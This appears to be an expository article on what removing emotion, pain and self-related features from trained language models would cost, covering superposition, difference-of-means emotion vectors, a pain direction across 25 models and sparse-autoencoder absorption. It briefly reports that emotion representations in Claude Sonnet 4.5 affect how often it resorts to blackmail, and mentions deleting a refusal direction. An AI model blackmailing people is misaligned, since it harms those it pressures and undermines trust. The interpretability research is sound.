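# What it would cost to remove emotional or self-related features from a trained neural network

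## What it means to remove a feature from a network

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. After training, patterns of activity inside the network represent properties of the text it is processing, for example that a passage is in French, that a character is afraid, or that the speaker is an AI assistant. A property that the network represents in this way is a *feature*. Researchers can now find some of these patterns and weaken or delete them.

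An *affect feature* represents an emotion, pain, or valence (how good or bad a feeling is), whoever the text attributes it to. A *self-related feature* represents the model's own identity, states, abilities or supposed mind. Removing either kind can cause *collateral damage*, the loss of abilities that nobody meant to remove, because most features share parts of the network with other features. The amount of damage depends on how the network stores its features and what it uses them for.

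### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the results back to them. The vector that accumulates these additions is called the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it.

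A layer has two main components. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the stream at each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

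where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that arrives from the layer below and $h'_\ell$ is the same stream after attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Applied layer after layer, it makes the stream at any depth equal to the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added.

Because of this additive design, information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A feature that an early layer writes is therefore available to every later layer. Deleting a feature at one layer also does not stop a later layer from writing it again.

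The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, but a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

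### Features, directions and neurons

A neuron is a single unit of the network, whose activity is one number that depends on the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) begins with the remark that it would be very convenient if each neuron corresponded to one clean feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. This is rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Deleting that neuron to remove city names would also damage the network's handling of dates.

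Researchers therefore mostly work with directions instead. A vector of a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a *direction* is a line in that space along which a feature varies. It usually mixes many neurons. In the simplest model, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take as their starting point, the network's activity is a weighted sum of directions:

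$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. An ideal removal would set one $f_i$ to zero and leave every other term unchanged.

Barez and colleagues set two tests for a candidate feature. Its activity has to predict the concept, and changing it has to change behaviour connected with the concept. In a real network, even a direction that passes both tests may be only one of several representations of the same concept. In their example, researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request, but it may not be the model's only representation of refusal. Deleting that direction could leave the others in place.

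### Polysemantic, distributed, superposed

These three words all describe a mismatch between neurons and concepts, and they are easy to confuse.

A single neuron or direction is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated features, such as cities and dates.

A thing's representation is *distributed* when several neurons carry it jointly. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A network could have one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, such as green squares or red circles. Or it could have one neuron for green and one for square, and represent a green square by activating both. The second representation is distributed, even though each neuron has a single clear meaning. Deleting the green neuron would stop the network from representing any shape as green, but it could still represent the shapes.

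Features are *superposed* when they share a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. Their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some of them overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which two neurons represent three colours, with red at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue at $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$. These directions point to the corners of a triangle, and pure red also produces a smaller, negative value along the green and blue directions. Shi and colleagues call this cross-talk interference. A network can function despite it when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

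*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that superposition is one form of distributed representation. It produces polysemantic neurons, but a neuron can be polysemantic without it. For example, green might raise the activity of two neurons equally, while square raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The first neuron then responds to both properties, even though their directions are at right angles. Switching off that neuron would harm both features, whereas deleting the direction for green would leave square untouched. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes the same distinction. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition and how much from rotated directions like these or from redundancy that training happens to produce. This matters for removal because deleting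 a feature's direction can damage other features if they are in superposition, but not if the directions are merely rotated.

Researchers use several methods to find, weaken or remove features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to split activations into many rarely active features, which are then candidates for removal. *Ablation* removes a component or direction from a network to see what changes. *Steering* adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream, which strengthens the feature or, if the multiple is negative, weakens it. *Concept erasure* changes the activations so that a chosen class of predictors can no longer recover a concept from them. *Unlearning* instead changes the parameters, through further training meant to remove what a model learned from some data (the forget set) while keeping what it learned from the rest (the retain set).

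### Three kinds of entanglement

All these tools face the problem of *entanglement*, in which changing one feature or ability also changes another. Entanglement can arise in three ways, which differ greatly in how far they allow a feature to be removed without affecting others.

Two concepts may occur together in the data. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction for pain in 25 language models, but pain in text often appears alongside crying, yelling, injury and negative emotion. If a researcher computes a direction by subtracting ordinary sentences from painful ones, the result may partly be a direction for crying or harm, and deleting it deletes those too. This problem comes from the researcher's sample of text, and a better sample reduces it. Tagliabue and colleagues compared their painful sentences with others that shared one property with pain but involved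 no pain, such as a threat that does no harm or the feel of a weighted blanket.

Two directions may overlap even when the researcher has identified both correctly. Deleting one then removes part of the other, by an amount that depends on the angle between them. Such overlap often occurs because the layer has too few dimensions to keep its features separate. In one synthetic experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, the learned directions became orthogonal once the layer had as many dimensions as classes to represent. A wider network, or one with its features arranged differently, could in principle keep the two directions separate.

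However, some overlaps may exist for a reason. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) hypothesises that related concepts overlap because their meanings are related, and that forcing them to right angles could distort them. It draws on an argument by the early neural network theorists Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that a network generalises automatically because it represents related things in overlapping ways. If fear and danger overlap for that reason, the network loses something however neatly they are separated, and the case starts to resemble the third kind.

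The third kind is shared computation, where two abilities depend on the same step. The standard example is the induction head, a part of the attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) observes that components this simple contribute to arbitrary tasks, often in non-obvious ways, and contrasts them with specialised parts such as neurons that detect French. Removing the French detectors should mostly affect French, while removing the induction heads would affect anything that relies on repeating a pattern from earlier in the text. *Talking Heads* reports a similar case, in which a mechanism that two models used to suppress certain items in the context during one task also underlies an abstraction common to many behaviours that retrieve information from context.

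Removing a feature unavoidably harms another ability only when both use the same computation. Cleaner data and better geometry can separate distinct features, but they can't remove a shared step for one ability and keep it for another. An ability that depends on the removed step survives only if the network has another way to reach the same result, or if further training builds one.

There is some reason to expect this third kind among affect features. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, argues that learning to represent what people feel probably helps such a model predict what they will say or do. A frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. If the same representation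 also shapes the model's own replies, a developer could not delete it from the replies and keep it for the predictions. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two uses share a representation to that extent.

### What a removal could be aimed at

"Removing emotion from a model" can mean removing any of three things. The most superficial is talk about feelings. A developer can train a model never to write that it is sad or afraid, but this training may leave the internal features behind those words unchanged.

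The second target is the internal representation of feelings, which can affect behaviour even when no emotional word appears. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence which activities the model prefers and how often it resorts to misconduct such as blackmail.

The last target is felt experience, meaning whether being in the state is like anything for the system. No present method measures that. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results do not imply any subjective experience, and Tagliabue and colleagues call the functional state they study "pain" rather than "suffering", partly because "suffering" plausibly presupposes consciousness. An experiment can establish that the system no longer talks about the state, or that a particular representation no longer has any effect. Drawing a conclusion about experience from either result requires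 a theory of which representations, if any, are felt, and there is no agreed theory.

### Why removal is under discussion

The motive is largely moral. If the capacity to suffer, or to model oneself, is what gives a being moral status, then removing it from an AI system might prevent suffering, or might lower the system's moral status and so reduce what people owe it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gave the best-known statement of this worry in *Artificial Suffering* (2021), which calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. The paper lists four necessary conditions for suffering: conscious experience, a conscious model of oneself, states of negative valence, and "transparency", which means that the system cannot experience those states as mere representations. On his account, blocking any one of these would prevent suffering.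 The self-model and negative valence correspond roughly to self-related and affect features, although Metzinger means conscious states and a feature need not be conscious. *Saving Artificial Minds* (Dung, 2025) argues that there is a significant probability that AI systems capable of suffering will arrive soon, and assesses approaches to reducing that risk. *Digital suffering* (2022) proposes monitoring advanced digital systems and keeping them out of states with the functional markers of suffering. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case for a ban rests on a category error.

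The philosophical literature already contains guesses about how such changes would affect a system's performance. Metzinger suggests that the drive to go on existing no matter what, a deep source of human suffering, may not be necessary for higher intelligence, in which case a rational machine could do without it. But he also cites Agarwal and Edelman, who think a system could keep its self-model and its aversion to bad states while recognizing them as representations. They think this would add to its computational load and might make it less efficient.

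Researchers can test such guesses in language models by removing the affect features or the self-related features from a trained network and measuring how much its abilities decline. Four abilities are most worth checking: reasoning (reaching a conclusion through steps that depend on one another), *theory of mind* (inferring what others believe, want or feel and predicting their behaviour from it), planning (choosing present steps with a later goal in view), and instruction-following (doing what a request asks within the limits it sets).

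## Finding the emotional and self-related features

Removing a feature requires a target, usually a vector. Most researchers who look for emotions in language models compute this vector with the same short calculation and differ mainly in the texts they use.

### The difference of means

The calculation starts with two sets of texts, one that contains the concept and one that does not. The researcher runs both through the network, records the residual stream at one layer, averages the recorded vectors within each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

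$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

Anything the two sets have in common cancels out. If they differed only in the concept, $v$ would point along the concept's direction. But real texts always differ in other ways, such as sentence length, and $v$ includes those differences too.

A second step removes some of this contamination. The researcher takes further texts with no emotional content and computes the principal components of their activity, meaning the directions along which it varies most. That variation presumably has causes other than emotion, so the researcher subtracts from $v$ whatever part of it lies along those components:

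$$\hat v = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i \cdot v)\,u_i$$

Here $u_1$ to $u_k$ are the components, each with length one. For example, suppose the stream had only two dimensions, $v$ was $(3, 2)$, and neutral texts varied only along the second dimension. The cleaned vector would be $(3, 0)$.

Researchers conventionally remove enough components to account for half the variance in the neutral texts. Hollowell (2026) reused this step in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* and suspects that the removed components encode word frequency, length and formatting, but did not measure what they contain. If one of them also encodes a little emotional information, this step would remove that too.

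To measure how strongly a new text expresses the concept, the researcher takes the dot product of the network's activity on that text with the vector. The result is called the text's projection onto the vector, and a vector used this way is called a probe.

### The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the method to 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who feels that emotion, for a total of about 205,000 stories. They read ten random stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the stories contained the intended emotion.

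They recorded the residual stream while the model read each story and averaged it over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the results over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The fear vector therefore represents how fear stories differ from the average emotional story, rather than from calm prose. Anything all 171 emotions share, such as the presence of a character who feels something, cancels out, so deleting the vectors might leave it in place.

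Finally, they projected out the components that explained 50% of the variance in a set of neutral transcripts. This made the readings less noisy from token to token, but the raw vectors gave the same qualitative results. For most of their analysis, they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The researchers tested the vectors on a large collection of documents and chat logs that they had not used to extract them. The passages that projected most strongly onto each vector illustrated the right emotion. The researchers also multiplied each vector by the unembedding matrix, which converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. The "desperate" vector raised the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised those of "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

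A stricter test changed the meaning of a prompt while keeping nearly all its words. A user says they feel great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version and 8,000 mg, a life-threatening amount, in the other. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. The user's words are cheerful in both versions, so the vector must be responding to the danger.

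The vectors' arrangement also resembles the one psychologists find in human ratings of emotions. The component that explains the most variance among the vectors (26%) correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, across the 45 emotions for which ratings exist. The next (15%) correlates at 0.66 with arousal, or intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check, because they expect that the emotion words alone might yield a similar arrangement. Hollowell later confirmed this in part. In six models from Google's Gemma 2 family, vectors computed from the tokens' initial vectors, before any layer had run, already correlated with human valence ratings at about 0.5. At the layer two-thirds of the way up, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.78. Some of the humanlike arrangement is therefore present before the network processes any context, so the arrangement alone, unlike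 the Tylenol test, doesn't show that the network worked out anything from context.

### How far the vectors depend on the texts and the procedure

A vector for fear should capture fear in general, not just in the researcher's stories. Several teams have tested this by changing the texts, and the results are encouraging for the broad structure. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) compared directions from neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions with directions from eight datasets of human-written text, including Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Average cosine similarities (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) were between 0.83 and 0.94. However, individual texts scattered widely around the average directions, and classifiers that used only this emotional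 part of the network's activity named the right emotion just 39% to 47% of the time.

*A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) found that emotion vectors from one dataset could be used on another with little loss of accuracy. But of the roughly 100 to 200 neurons in each layer that seemed specific to emotion in a given dataset, only about ten recurred across datasets, and some represented a different emotion when the prompt changed. This is another reason to remove directions rather than individual neurons.

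Valence is easier to find than arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's readings for 44,728 English words with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, probably because arousal depends on a situation, which a single word doesn't provide. Arousal results also depend on which stories are used. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Claude study on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and had each write a set of stories. Valence appeared in both models with both sets, at peak correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. Arousal reached correlations above 0.4 with Gemma's stories but at most 0.21 with those from Apertus, whichever model processed them.

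The best layer also varies. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, measured how similar the vectors for 20 emotions were to one another at four depths of a 24-layer model. The emotions were most distinct in the middle, where the average cosine was 0.36, compared with 0.96 a quarter of the way up and 0.93 in the last layer. In Apertus-8B, van der Ben and colleagues found almost no correlation with valence in the first half of the network. In Gemma-4-E4B, with the stories from Apertus, the correlation peaked at layer 16 of 42 and had nearly vanished by layer 18. The two-thirds rule from the Claude study would have led a researcher to layer 28, well past the peak. The emotions were still arranged in much the same way there, so the information was probably still present, but valence no longer dominated the arrangement.

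The model's task also matters. Maheswaran and Desarkar trained a classifier to identify one of six emotions from the activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed tweets. The classifier's accuracy peaked at 57% when the prompt contained only the tweet, and at 81% when the prompt also asked for the emotion. A vector found while the model processes text without a task may therefore differ from the one active during an emotional task.

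Differences in procedure can outweigh differences between models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), a companion study, compared how models from five families arrange 21 emotions relative to one another and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But within Mistral 7B, the arrangement from reading passages correlated at only 0.09 with the one from writing stories, and in Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was 0.36. Storing the model's numbers less precisely also changed the result substantially, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.53 between the two versions of each model. Two studies can therefore report rather different fear vectors for the same model, and deleting one may not delete the other.

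### The pain direction

Pain is harder to isolate than most emotions because it has no clear opposite. Not being in pain is different from being calm or cheerful. The main dataset that Tagliabue and colleagues built has 200 sentences in ten categories. Five describe pain:

- physical pain
- psychological pain, such as grief
- social pain, such as humiliation
- moral injury, where someone has to act against their values
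- cognitive pain, such as repeated failure or lasting confusion

The other five categories are controls: fear, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), bad states of the world, bodily sensations that do not hurt, and neutral statements. The pain direction is the average activity for the first five categories minus the average for the controls, which should leave mostly what grief, humiliation and a broken arm have in common. Including fear among the controls also pushes the pain direction away from fear, which can lower any overlap later measured between the two.

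They wrote the dataset in two versions. S1 follows a rigid template and changes only one or two key words between categories, while S2 uses freer, more natural sentences. Each sentence ended with "I feel:", and they read the activity at the colon, where pain and the controls were easiest to tell apart. They cleaned the vector as described above, using the control sentences as neutral text. To choose a layer, they repeatedly held out a fifth of the sentences, computed the vector from the rest, and scored it on the held-out sentences.

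The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence projects higher on the vector than a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On sentences not used to compute the vector, S2 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 across the 25 models, and S1 scored between 0.85 and 0.94. Models with 2 billion parameters did about as well as those with 72 billion, and base models, which have not been trained as assistants, did about as well as instruction-tuned ones. The direction therefore seems to come from learning to predict text.

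But high separation shows only that the two sets of sentences differ in some consistent way, which might be injury rather than pain. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this with sentences that describe an injury and state that it does not hurt. Painful sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on the S2 vector, while these numb sentences scored between 0.4 below and 0.3 above. In every model, the numb sentences scored lower than the painful ones but higher than all the other controls. The vector therefore responds somewhat to injury, but much more to felt pain. The response to injury shrank when they averaged over the whole sentence instead of reading only the last token, perhaps because the model had not yet fully processed the statement that nothing hurt by the last token.

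They also checked whether the meanings of individual words could produce the same result. They applied their recipe to four static word embeddings, which are older tables that give each word one fixed vector whatever its context, and compared the results with those of the language models on three measures. The first was separation, and the second was whether the S1 and S2 vectors agreed. The third used 420 short conversations and was the difference between the average reading when the user mistreats the model and the average reading when the user describes their own suffering.

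| | Language models | GloVe 100 | GloVe 300 | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of pain from controls (S2, AUC) | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Cosine between the S1 and S2 vectors | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Harm to the model minus user's suffering | 1.03 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.44 |

Word meanings alone separate pain from the controls quite well, so an AUC of 0.85 would be poor evidence that a network represents pain. The other two rows are more informative because the word tables don't reproduce either of the language models' results. In the language models, two differently worded datasets lead to similar vectors, and the vector distinguishes who is suffering.

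### Why the labelled features did not work

Before computing the pain direction, Tagliabue and colleagues looked for an existing one. Research groups have published sparse autoencoders for several open models, with short labels such as "pain and suffering" on many of the features. If the labels were reliable, a developer could find every feature labelled as pain and switch it off.

The team ran their sentences through Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 2B and made 15 comparisons, such as all pain against all controls, or physical pain against harmless sensation. They took the 50 features whose activity differed most in each comparison and kept those that appeared in at least three comparisons. None of the remaining 110 features reliably tracked pain. Most captured the outward expression of emotion, negative valence in general, or situations of escape, injury and recovery. Only one of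 seven features labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort" became active, and only in one or two comparisons. None became active when the sentences began with "I am a human in pain."

Yet the models evidently had the information, since they completed all 20 physical-pain sentences with "Pain". Tagliabue and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Pain may be distributed across features with other labels, or it may lie in a direction that the autoencoder does not separate cleanly. The models may also have no distinctive representation of pain, and use a mixture of other representations when they write about it.

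The pain direction they later found does not rule out the third explanation, because a difference of means yields a vector whether pain is one feature or a regular mixture of several. The agreement between S1 and S2 makes a common direction more plausible, but that direction could still be the sum of several features.

Research on the autoencoders themselves supports the first two explanations. One known problem is *feature splitting*, in which a feature that takes up one unit in a small autoencoder is spread over several in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of "math" splitting into "algebra", "geometry" and so on. It also reports separate units for words that start with a capital L and a lower-case l. Splitting is manageable if the researcher finds all the parts.

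*Feature absorption*, which they discovered, is harder to notice. It arises when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder could represent it with two active units, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". But training penalises the autoencoder for every unit it activates. It can reduce this penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the unit for "short" and leaving the general unit off whenever that word appears. The autoencoder still reconstructs the activity perfectly, but its "starts with S" unit no longer detects every word that starts with S.

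Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only in the presence of another, the unit for the more general feature stopped responding whenever both were present. They then found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, where a unit that seemed to mean "starts with S" did not respond to "short". The unit for "short" supplied the missing information instead. It pointed about a fifth as much along the "starts with S" direction as the general unit did, but was about five times as active. When they removed the part along that direction, the unit no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

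Concepts related to pain form the kind of hierarchy that produces this. Grief and humiliation usually imply pain, so an autoencoder might give each its own unit with some pain mixed in, and leave its general pain unit off when those units are active. Nobody has shown that this happened in the three models above. If it did, switching off the unit labelled "pain" would not remove the pain mixed into the more specific units.

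The opposite can also happen. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for cases in which specific concepts collapse into a general one, as when apple, banana and pear share a single fruit direction. They derived the point at which this becomes the cheaper solution. Let $k$ be the number of specific concepts present at once, $\alpha$ the size of what distinguishes each from the general concept, and $\lambda$ the penalty per active unit. Giving each concept a unit costs $k\lambda$. Using only the general unit costs $\lambda$, plus an error of $k\alpha^2$ for the lost distinctions. The general unit is therefore cheaper when the penalty exceeds

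$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In tests on artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of this value in all 30 settings. An autoencoder with a high penalty might therefore merge fear, dread and panic into one unit, and a researcher who deleted that unit to remove panic would also remove fear and dread.

Better training reduces these problems. *C²R* (2026) describes a method with the lowest rates of splitting and absorption among the designs that still reconstructed the network's activity accurately. Autoencoders can also help find emotional features. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) picked out features by their effect on how models recognise emotions, which avoids relying on labels, and found about 250 such features per model on average. This suggests that even with a good autoencoder, a developer trying to remove emotional features would have to deal with a few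 hundred of them, rather than one per emotion.

### Why self-related features are harder to define

A researcher who wants a fear vector can ask for stories about fear. It is less clear what to ask for when looking for a model's self, because "self" has several meanings that call for different texts.

One kind of self-related feature represents identity, such as the information that the system is Claude and that Anthropic made it. To find these features, a researcher could compare prompts that give the model its own name with prompts that give it another. The Assistant character is separate from this identity. Sofroniew and colleagues liken it to a character in a novel that the network is writing, with traits that developers have trained into it. The network can write other characters, and it could keep the Assistant's manner under a different name. One published direction, the Assistant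 Axis, targets the Assistant character.

For claims of consciousness, texts in which an AI affirms or denies having feelings are easy to collect, but the statements may reflect training more than anything else in the network. Tagliabue and colleagues found that models often recited a denial even while the pain direction was active. A vector built from such texts might capture only the tendency to affirm or deny feelings.

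Introspection, the ability to report one's own internal states correctly, is the hardest to find. Researchers can't identify it by collecting example texts, because the same sentence, "I am unsure about this", can be an accurate report on one occasion and a stock phrase on another. They would need to measure the model's state independently and compare correct reports with incorrect ones. A model could lose this ability and still know its name, play the Assistant and talk about consciousness.

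Researchers also need to know whose emotion a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, and computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. They expected the Assistant might have vectors of its own, but found none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used almost the same vector for the current speaker's fear whether that speaker was the human or the assistant. It used another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other party's fear. Replacing the human and assistant labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. They can't rule out that they missed a vector specific to the Assistant. But if there is none, deleting the vector for the current speaker's fear to change the Assistant would also affect every frightened character the model reads or writes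 about.

The pain direction, too, could represent either the model's own pain or the pain of whoever speaks next. In the 420 conversations, it was more active in all 25 models when the user mistreated the model than when the user described their own suffering. This result fits both interpretations, because Tagliabue and colleagues took their readings when the model was about to reply and was therefore the next speaker.

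They tried to separate these possibilities by changing the setting and measuring how much of the difference remained. When they swapped the roles, so that the assistant mistreated the user and the user was about to reply, 77% of the difference remained. The difference stayed the same or grew slightly when they gave the model one of nine identities, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot. It fell to 22% when they presented each conversation as lines in a book that the user was writing. That framing also reduced the overall spread of the readings to a little over half its usual size, so part of the fall is unrelated to the self. The results fit a direction that tracks the next speaker, but they do not settle the matter, because nobody knows whether a model given the name Marie Curie in a prompt represents itself as her.

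### Errors to expect

The texts in an experiment often share a style that a classifier can use to predict the right answer. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a character's emotion even when the character hides it or is talking about something else. On held-out dialogues, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 71% and 83% of the time for four kinds of dialogue and 39% of the time for a fifth. Chance would be 7%. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion in them. The classifier had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues, which testing on more dialogues of the same kind could not reveal.

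Grammatical person can also confound the results. In the conversations about pain, the user who mistreats the model says "you", while the user who suffers says "I". Tagliabue and colleagues therefore wrote 60 kind messages to the model, also in the second person. These scored −0.03 on the pain direction, far below the +0.43 for mistreatment but above the −0.35 for neutral conversations, so being addressed may account for some of the effect. When they changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", the score's rise above neutral shrank by about half. The target of the insult evidently matters, but the wording may explain part of the remaining rise.

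The way researchers select components can also create the pattern they find. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, re-examined a claim that models represent the size of numbers through neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls. When they stopped selecting neurons by the shape of their response, they found that every model had neurons that peak at a particular number. The models did represent size, but the earlier selection method had predetermined what form the representation would appear to take.

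Finally, the label on a feature may be wrong. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports on the three features in a Llama model that were most active on texts about boredom, excitement and confusion. The words each feature promoted in the model's output suggest a different label: "wait" and "patience" for the "boredom" feature, "festival", "concert" and "camping" for "excitement", and "street" and "sidewalk" for "confusion". Deleting the "confusion" feature might therefore make the model worse at describing a city instead of making it less confused.

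## Predicting side effects from overlapping directions

Before changing the network, a researcher who has a vector for fear or pain can estimate how deleting it would affect other features. The estimate uses only the angles between the vectors. The estimated damage is almost zero for unrelated features, but for related ones, such as pain and fear, it depends heavily on how the researcher computed the vectors.

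### Why networks let directions overlap

To find out why networks store features in superposition, with overlapping directions, Elhage and colleagues trained very small ones in which they knew every feature in advance. The input was a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number was zero with a fixed probability, the *sparsity*, and otherwise fell at random between 0 and 1. The network had to compress this list, $x$, into a shorter one, $h$, and then rebuild it:

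$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature, $b$ is a set of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training usually penalised errors on some features more than on others, so that the features differed in importance.

In the simplest experiment, five features had to fit into two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, or 80 in 20, also stored more features as sparsity rose. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the network stored two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity, because opposite pairs are an efficient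 arrangement.

This packing causes interference. Directions in the pentagon are 72 or 144 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully present, the network also gets a reading of 0.31 for each of the two neighbouring features and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, and a slightly negative constant reduces the positive ones. If two features are present at once, the false readings can add up, but at 90% sparsity any given pair occurs together only 1% of the time.

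For a network without the ReLU step, Elhage and colleagues write the error as roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum is the error from features that the network fails to store, and the second is the error from interference. In such a network, it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. ReLU changes this because negative interference costs nothing when only one feature is present.

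The same reasoning suggests that a large model could store an enormous number of features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of dimensions a layer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but roughly with the square of the number present at once. This holds even if later layers read each feature with a simple dot product.

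### How related features are arranged

Features in the toy networks were mostly independent, whereas fear and danger often occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made features occur together, the network placed them at right angles if it had room, side by side if it had less, and merged them into one if it had less still. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) found the same tendency in 1,200 small networks. Two chosen features ended up nearly opposite in 5% of networks when they occurred independently, and in 48% when they occurred together as rarely as the study's design allowed.

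In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network on real text, to compress and rebuild lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. When they compressed the lists strongly, or penalised large weights during training, related words formed clusters instead of regular pentagons. Interference between these words was partly useful. For example, "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". If language models do the same with emotions, the overlap between pain and fear carries information about which states tend to occur together, and removing the overlap would also remove that information.

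Some features also need more than one direction to represent them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) challenges the assumption that every representation lies along a single line and searches for features with several dimensions. For example, language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. Deleting one direction would flatten the circle into a line, so the network might confuse April with October but still tell January from July. Emotions could behave similarly, since the emotion vectors in the Claude study varied along both valence and arousal.

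*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) offers a more pessimistic view. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the researchers could display each neuron's activity as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and its neurons divided the picture into orderly parts. The other learned to copy the finished picture by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and its internal images were disorganised.

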